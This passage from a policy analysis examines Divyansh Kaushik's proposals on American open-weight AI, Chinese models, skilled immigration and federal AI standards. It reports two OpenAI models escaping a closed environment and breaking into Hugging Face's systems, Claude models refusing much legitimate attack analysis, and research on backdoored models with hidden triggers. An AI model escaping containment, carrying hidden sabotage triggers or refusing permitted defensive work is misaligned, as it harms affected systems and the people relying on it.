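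The $200 comparison overstates the problem, because that is the price of a top-tier subscription and the same companies offer cheaper and free versions. The argument is stronger for a ministry, hospital or start-up that wants to serve thousands of people and adapt the model to local needs. Even users of a free model have to pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and public lenders could help finance these.

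The US government has since moved some way towards his position. Its AI plan of July 2025 called for "leading open models founded on American values", as Interconnects' *The White House's Plan for Open Models* reports. In February 2026 it announced new financing programmes at both of the lenders Kaushik had named, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). It also announced a World Bank fund and a branch of the Peace Corps that would send technical volunteers to help partner countries use AI in public services. The main difference is that this programme promotes packages of American AI technology in general, while Kaushik wanted the lenders to back open-weight models.

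### Military ties and hidden triggers

Kaushik also has a security reason for wanting to crowd out Chinese models. In the interview, he said that DeepSeek was influenced by the state and had documented ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and that someone had scrubbed the evidence from the internet. If so, outsiders would struggle to check that evidence. An unnamed US official made a similar accusation about DeepSeek to Reuters later that month.

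At a House hearing on 25 June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said a committee investigation had found that DeepSeek was sending Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party (U.S. Congress (2025)). That charge applies to DeepSeek's own app and online service, since people who run the downloaded model on their own computers need not send the company anything. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) says that the Chinese military is adopting Chinese models, but an army can download an open-weight model without its developer's help. Kaushik's legal argument in his Senate testimony is stronger. He said that a 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence, and that law would apply even to a company with no military ties.

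Researchers at Anthropic have shown that a developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular trigger sets off harmful behaviour. Kaushik fears that a state could use such a model for sabotage, causing damage months or years after it began running in critical infrastructure or consumer devices. TBPN Digest's *RAND researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson* (2025) points out that defenders would struggle to find the flaw because they would not know which trigger to look for. Unlike the risk to data, this risk would be present in the downloaded weights.

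Kaushik complained that Washington restricted exports to China without placing matching limits on imports. He wanted to restrict the use of Chinese AI software in American systems and in US-backed projects abroad. The second restriction would be much easier to enforce, because a lender can make it a condition of a loan, while anyone with an internet connection can copy model weights.

Government tests have found weaknesses in these models, but not the sabotage Kaushik describes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. CNAS says the center found serious security vulnerabilities and close agreement with the Communist Party's ideology. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, such as hijacking webcams, while comparable American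 models refused nearly all of them. This is a good reason to keep such a model away from sensitive systems, but weak safeguards could come from haste or indifference just as well as from a plan. People can also remove the safeguards from American open-weight models.

### Ban, test or compete

After the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the White House and Congress considered several proposals to ban or severely limit such models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. Much of the technology industry objected. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that American leadership will depend on an open ecosystem that reaches every part of the economy, not on any single frontier model.

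Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) shares Kaushik's hopes for American open-weight models but rejects his limits on Chinese ones. It argues that people will adopt the best model whatever its origin, so the United States should build better ones. It says that calls for restrictions cite threats to national security with "little to no supporting evidence", and that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. For example, it blames US tariffs on Chinese electric cars for higher prices and less choice at home while Chinese manufacturers took over markets elsewhere.

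An incident in July 2026 shows the harm a ban on Chinese models could do. Two OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude models, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an exploit and launching one. The company made progress with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai that Nvidia had compressed to run faster. A ban would have taken that tool away when no American open-weight model was as good.

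Given what CAISI found, Brookings goes too far in saying there is almost no evidence of a threat. It is closer to the truth about sabotage. Its claim that open models are easier to inspect holds only up to a point, because nobody can read billions of numerical weights line by line as they could read ordinary software.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* gives countries such as Kenya another reason to prefer open weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide over concerns about cyberattacks, and they stayed offline for 18 days. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, at about a fifth of the price of leading American models and within one percentage point of their performance. R Street argues that developers in Nairobi or Jakarta won't commit to technology that Washington can switch off. This strengthens Kaushik's case for exporting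 open weights, since no government can recall a model once people have downloaded it. It also suggests that price is only part of the problem he was trying to solve.

CNAS takes a position between a ban and open competition. It wants more testing, so that government and industry can manage the risks of Chinese models using evidence. It also wants direct action against Chinese developers, whom it accuses of smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has floated sanctions over it, according to the Trivium China Podcast. CNAS's approach fits the evidence better than a general ban does, because it can treat a model in a power station differently from one that helps a student with homework. But a model with a well-hidden trigger, Kaushik's hardest case, could still pass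 the tests.

Commercial interests complicate the debate. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American labs would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition. Nvidia profits when more people run models on its chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended using excellent open models.

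The part of Kaushik's plan that Brookings and R Street like is also open to an objection, because publishing American weights gives them to everyone, including the Chinese military. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use. Withholding the chips China needs to train a strong model achieves less if an American company publishes one. Publishing American weights probably does little harm for now, because China's own open-weight models are better. It would do more harm if Kaushik's strategy succeeded and the best open-weight model were American, although China would still need chips to run it at scale.

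### How the two countries compare

Kimi K3 made the American weakness in open-weight models hard to dispute. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) called the 2.8-trillion-parameter model the largest open-weight model to date and placed it slightly below the top closed models overall. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). Counterpoint found no Western open-weight model as capable as K3 or GLM-5.2.

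The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) likewise reports that open-weight models from Meta, Google and Nvidia lag behind Chinese ones in tests of coding, intelligence and agentic tasks. A software company choosing a coding model would probably notice the difference, but a school or clinic might not, so cheap financing and local support could still persuade it to choose an American model.

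The evidence so far gives little support to the idea of a compounding lead. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited the research group Epoch AI's calculation that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. That average does not show whether the gap grew or shrank. But Kimi K3's scores, only slightly below those of the top closed models, do not suggest that it has widened, even though the US share of the world's AI computing power has grown greatly since 2022. American labs may be further ahead than public comparisons suggest, because they do not offer every model to everyone. According to the R Street Institute, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to only a small number of organisations in April 2026.

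Kaushik's prediction that Chinese models would spread has held up better:

- On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, the share of Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later, according to the Takshashila Institution.
- By July 2026 the five most used models there were all Chinese and all open-weight, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported.
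- Developers have made more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, more than from Meta's and Google's models combined, according to the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*.

OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, so its figures overstate the Chinese share of all AI use. The figures also do not show what people in Kenya or other swing states have chosen. But they suggest that Kaushik defined the problem too narrowly. Start-ups in rich countries also turned to Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to adapt. Loans from a development bank will not win those customers back, and American companies would need to publish better models to do so.

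Beijing may give them an opening. In July 2026 Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". But nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. Draft export controls followed in October, which CNAS saw as a possible shift away from China's longtime embrace of open-weight models.

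In mid-2025 Kaushik described China's export control system as immature, with detailed rules for goods with both civilian and military uses dating only from December 2024. If Beijing now uses that system to hold back its best models, the Chinese models people have already downloaded will keep working but gradually fall behind. Countries that rely on them would need a replacement, and an American open-weight model would be an obvious candidate if a good enough one existed by then.

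## Skilled immigration, research security and federal work on AI standards

Kaushik argues that the United States owes its lead in AI to its public laboratories and the foreign scientists who want to work there, as well as its chips. He made this case on 12 September 2024, when he testified before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources at a hearing on the Department of Energy's role in advanced computing research.

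### What he told the Senate

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories and 35 user facilities, which give outside scientists access to equipment such as supercomputers. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Divyansh Kaushik*, Kaushik credited these labs and facilities with several advances behind modern AI. Sandia National Laboratories invented the clean room used to make chips. Department-funded research laid the groundwork for programmable graphics processors, and in 2017 the department worked with Nvidia on NVLink, a fast connection between chips.

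He wanted the laboratories to build AI for national security, energy and science because companies often lack the sensitive data or see no quick profit in such work. His examples included classified models to help monitor foreign nuclear activity, models to forecast demand on the electricity grid, and the "cloud lab", where AI sets up, runs and analyses experiments with little human help.

Kaushik told senators that both the computing needs and the parameters of OpenAI's models had grown a millionfold in six years. The claim about computing is plausible, but the one about parameters is almost certainly wrong. OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters, so a millionfold increase would give 117 trillion, about forty times the size of Kimi K3. His point that a large new data centre in Virginia could wait about seven years for a grid connection doesn't depend on either figure.

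China's 13th Five-Year Plan named the US national laboratories Argonne, Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley as models, and Kaushik said China's research budget had grown by 10% a year for seven years, enough to nearly double it. He also described "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of joining civilian research to military aims. His main evidence was a 2018 article by You Zheng, a vice-president of Tsinghua University. You Zheng wrote that a military commission had entrusted Tsinghua with building a laboratory for military AI, and that military requirements would guide the university's basic research.

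That is strong evidence about Tsinghua but weaker support for Kaushik's claim that Beijing has turned every laboratory, university and technology company into a potential tool of the military. The 2017 intelligence law gives that claim some further support.

According to the testimony, 59% of the world's top-tier AI researchers work in the United States, but only 20% took their first degree there. For the top 0.5% of researchers, the figures are 65% and 35%. Even if every top-tier researcher who took their first degree in the United States stayed, about two-thirds of those working in the country (39 of the 59 percentage points) would have to have studied elsewhere first. For the top 0.5%, the same calculation gives a little under half.

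Kaushik doubts that the United States could replace these people from its own universities. He said China produces four times as many bachelor's graduates in science and engineering as the United States and twice as many PhDs. He added that the United States never faced such an imbalance with the Soviet Union, whose population was close to its own. He cited Singapore's former leader Lee Kuan Yew, who thought America would stay ahead because it could recruit from the whole world while China drew on its own 1.3 billion people.

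### Screening foreign researchers

Research security means measures to stop foreign governments from exploiting open scientific research. Kaushik told a U.S. Senate hearing that he wants it done with "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". He cited an estimate by Bill Evanina, a former US counterintelligence chief, that 99.9% of the roughly 350,000 Chinese students in the country were there legitimately, which would leave about 350 who were not.

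Finding 350 people among 350,000 is difficult, even if Evanina's estimate was right. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a screening system catches all 350 but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 3,500 innocent students, ten for every real case. Kaushik's proposals partly avoid this problem because several of them sort research by its sensitivity before anyone has to judge the researcher:

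- Agencies should decide in advance which work is open and which is classified. He objected that the National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded research on hypersonics, the study of very fast flight, as basic science.
- Laboratories should separate open and secure work physically, as the Air Force Research Lab in Rome, New York, does by meeting university partners in a building outside its gate.
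- Officials should show scientists real cases of theft. He thought hypothetical warnings did little to persuade people trained to ask for evidence.
- The government should write better rules for research done jointly with companies, which he said existing policy did not adequately protect.

He opposed a blanket ban on hiring people from particular countries. He argued that American scientists need to know what their colleagues abroad are doing, and that many foreign-born researchers become citizens, obtain security clearances and work on national defence.

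The restrictions Kaushik supports are broader than the word "scalpel" suggests, however. He told Senator John Barrasso that no researcher paid with public money should work with anyone at the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven Chinese universities with close military ties. He also praised Presidential Proclamation 10043, a Trump-era order that bars certain Chinese graduate students and researchers connected to military-civil fusion. Both measures judge people by their institution, which is easier to check than their intentions, but Kaushik gave no evidence that these rules catch only the one student in a thousand he wanted to exclude.

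Barrasso argued for going further. He cited a 2020 Hoover Institution report that called the Seven Sons prime pathways for "harvesting" American research for military use, and asked why the Energy Department still worked with them. Helena Fu, the department's witness, answered that it had no bilateral cooperation with those universities. Kaushik said in his written testimony that researchers at the department's laboratories had published at least 60 papers with Seven Sons scientists in 2024. Both statements can be true, because scientists can write papers together without an agreement between their employers.

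Anyone can read a joint paper, so joint papers aren't evidence of theft, but working together can also pass on skills and unpublished results. Kaushik said that every case of intellectual property theft ultimately fed China's military, a much larger claim than the cases he described could support. At a later House hearing, Representative John Moolenaar said China would "buy what they can, and steal what they cannot" (Quaggin, *China willing to ‘buy’ or ‘steal’ US tech to get ahead*). But his evidence was mostly about chips, and speakers at the same hearing warned that American immigration and research policies could be holding back innovation.

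A general ban would also exclude Chinese students who would have stayed in the United States. Kaushik said that more than 90% of Chinese students who graduated from American universities in 2015 were still in the country, although the share was falling. A ban would prevent some theft, but it would also send a much larger number of trained scientists to work elsewhere, often in China.

### The visa proposals

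Kaushik has proposed changing a US visa policy that sends knowledge to China without any theft. Some foreign scholars on J-1 exchange visas must go home for two years after their programme if their field is on the State Department's "skills list" of expertise their country needs. In May 2023, Kaushik and Sykes pointed out in *State Department Must Urgently Update the Exchange Visitor Skills List* that the list still included computer science for China. The United States was therefore training Chinese scientists and then requiring them to take their knowledge to Chinese industry. Beijing had begun refusing to release them from the requirement, which suggests that it saw the benefit.

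Kaushik set out a wider programme that October in the Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking American Competitiveness*, a paper on President Biden's executive order on AI. Some of its ideas needed only a change in how agencies applied existing rules. For example, visas for people of "extraordinary ability" favoured winners of major international awards, which few researchers have early in their careers. Others would have used the government's discretion more boldly:

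- Officials could admit leading AI researchers under "parole", case-by-case permission to enter for a significant public benefit, while they waited for permanent residence.
- The State Department could reissue green cards that earlier administrations had failed to use. It had recovered more than 140,000 visas in this way to correct a counting error made between 1968 and 1976.
- The Labor Department could update Schedule A, a list of occupations short of American workers, which had not changed since 1991. Employers filling a listed job skip a certification process that takes about 300 days on average.

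Two more proposals concern people the government has already vetted. A visa lets its holder enter the country, so a student whose visa has expired can usually finish a degree but can't return from a conference abroad without a new one. Until 2004, many workers could renew their visas by post from inside the United States. The State Department stopped this when Congress required fingerprints, which were easier to collect at embassies. *Renew Visas at Home* (2022), an Institute for Progress paper that the think tank lists among Kaushik's publications, proposed restarting the service, charging a fee for fingerprinting and opening it to students for the first time. The FAS paper estimated that almost 450,000 science and engineering students could benefit.

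The other proposal was to keep waiving interviews for low-risk applicants, though officers would still run background checks and could call anyone in for an interview. Neufeld, Nice and Kaushik (2023), in *Visa Interview Waivers after COVID*, noted that consulates had issued 48% of temporary visas without an interview in 2022, and that applicants still waited about 100 days on average. The three wanted to keep the waivers at least until 80% of applicants in the main work, study and exchange categories could get an interview within three weeks. They said waivers had barely affected the number of people who overstayed, but Esterline (2023), in *The case for extending interview waivers for some non-immigrant visa applicants*, cautioned that there was little data on the results.

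Critics of skilled immigration object that employers use these visas to hire cheaper foreign staff in place of Americans. The objection is strongest against the Schedule A proposal, which would bypass the certification process that checks whether a qualified American is available. If the list is accurate, nobody loses a job, but an outdated list could harm qualified Americans who are available for the listed jobs. The objection hardly applies to renewals and interview waivers, which mainly save time for people already entitled to come. Green cards for people already working in the country may even help their American colleagues, since a worker who can easily change employers is harder to underpay. None of these papers estimates the effect on American workers' pay, which leaves the proposals open to criticism on opponents' main concern.

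Kaushik also told the Senate that more than half of the AI PhD graduates who leave the United States blame its immigration system. The figure covers only those who leave, so it doesn't measure how many graduates the country loses. When Senator Angus King asked about stapling a green card to every diploma, Kaushik called it "a worthy consideration" if it came with security provisions, such as sanctions for espionage.

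### What happened to the visa rules

The State Department removed China from the skills list in December 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exchange Visa Skills List Updated with Eye on Foreign Talent* (2024). This was Kaushik's clearest success, but Biden's AI order had called for the review, so his article was at most one influence among several.

Derentz (2024) explains in *Potential next steps for domestic visa renewals following the 2024 pilot program* that certain holders of the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, could renew it inside the United States, but only in a trial between January and April 2024. In a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the Office of Rep. Krishnamoorthi complained that most visa holders still had to leave the country to renew, and that waits were alarmingly long in early 2025.

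The State Department had extended visa interview waivers indefinitely after the pandemic, but in February 2025 it limited renewals without an interview to visas that had expired within the past 12 months instead of 48, according to Zaman's *Updates to Eligibility for Interview Waiver Applications at U.S. Consulates*. It ended the waivers for most categories, including most students, from 2 September 2025, according to the University of Washington's *Upcoming changes to visa interview waiver policy*. Consular officers now spend time interviewing people whom the government has already checked, a use of resources that Kaushik and his co-authors warned against.

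In May 2025 Rubio announced that the United States would revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields, a much broader measure than Kaushik had asked for. In August, however, President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September he imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. Spread over the usual six-year maximum stay, the charge adds nearly $17,000 a year to the cost of a worker, which a leading AI company can afford more easily than a start-up. The administration also gave higher-paid jobs better odds in the 2026 H-1B lottery. This partly addresses the complaint about cheap labour, but it disadvantages new graduates, including some of the researchers Kaushik hoped to keep.

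### Measuring safety at OpenAI and the NSF

In his work on AI standards, Kaushik returns to the question behind his doctoral research, whether a test measures what people think it does. In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* compared the company's safety work with NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Developers who follow the framework map a system's risks, measure them, manage them and govern the whole process.

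OpenAI had done some work under each of the first three headings. It mapped risks by choosing areas where language models had caused harm or seemed likely to. It measured them mostly by inviting more than 50 outside experts to make GPT-4 misbehave, and managed them mainly by training the model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI itself said the results were incomplete. For instance, the model would still write a program that calculated a person's attractiveness from their sex and race.

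But the comparison could not establish whether OpenAI had passed, because the framework sets no pass mark. NIST advised developers to evaluate the costs of failure "regularly" without specifying how often, or which costs were too high. It also told them to document a system's intended purpose, which is hard for a general chatbot because its developers don't know all the ways people will use it. The article therefore recommended that Congress give NIST more money for concrete metrics and for shared facilities where developers could voluntarily test advanced models.

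Better metrics need research, and Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, published that September, estimated how much of it the NSF was paying for. A keyword search of grants from the NSF's computing directorate for fiscal years 2018 to 2022 returned about 1,000 a year. The analysts drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, removed grants that had nothing to do with AI and sorted the rest by purpose. They found that 10% to 15% of AI money went mainly to making systems trustworthy:

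| Research area | Approximate share of AI grant money |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | 6% a year |
| Interpretability | 2% a year |
| Fairness | 2% a year |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |

Counting grants with trustworthiness as a secondary aim raised the share to about 18%. Programmes devoted to trustworthiness received only about $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million for all NSF AI research.

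The overall estimate is a reasonable first attempt, but the smaller shares are less reliable. After the analysts removed unrelated grants, each year's sample had fewer than 100, so 2% could represent just one or two awards of ordinary size. The apparent rise in privacy funding may also be partly due to chance. The analysts acknowledged that the categories depended on judgement too. One of their examples of robustness research, finding training data that teaches a model useful patterns instead of spurious ones, closely describes Kaushik's own work at Carnegie Mellon.

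They recommended larger dedicated programmes and wanted applicants for any AI grant to explain how their project would contribute to trustworthy AI. The NSF has continued to support the field. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one such effort.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

By the time Kaushik testified in 2024, NIST had an AI Safety Institute to develop tests for advanced models. He called its work with the Energy Department on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats "critical to our national security". The partnership made sense because NIST knows how to set standards and the department's laboratories have supercomputers and classified knowledge of weapons. Fu told the same hearing that the department's nuclear security agency had been testing both open and proprietary models for some time.

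The AI Safety Institute was short of money from the start. In January 2024 four senators asked for $10 million to set it up, according to Akin's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). Public Knowledge (2025) noted that NIST requested another $47.7 million that March for AI research, standards and testing. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), where Kaushik still worked, helped lead a letter from more than 80 organisations, companies and universities urging Congress to provide the full funding. Although the letter was institutional, its request matches the one in the GPT-4 article a year earlier.

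In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" from its name. The center kept testing models, including Chinese ones whose weaknesses it has reported. The White House also proposed cutting NIST's budget by 43% for fiscal 2026, but Congress rejected the request with support from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Foushee. Lawmakers instead gave NIST $1.85 billion, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) noted in an April letter asking for full funding of NIST's AI work the following year.

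*NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post by the grant-finding company Granted AI, puts NIST's AI allocation at $55 million and CAISI's share at $10 million, the same as in 2024 and 2025. If that is right, CAISI receives about half of one percent of NIST's budget, a modest sum for a body that has to examine the strongest models of several countries. A year of its funding would pay for fewer than two training runs at the price DeepSeek reported for V3.

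Executive Order 14409 has since established a classified assessment of frontier AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Secrecy is sensible when a test could reveal how to build a weapon, and it suits the work Kaushik wanted the national laboratories to do. It is less helpful for the public metrics that the GPT-4 article called for, because outsiders can't check results or reproduce tests that they aren't allowed to see.
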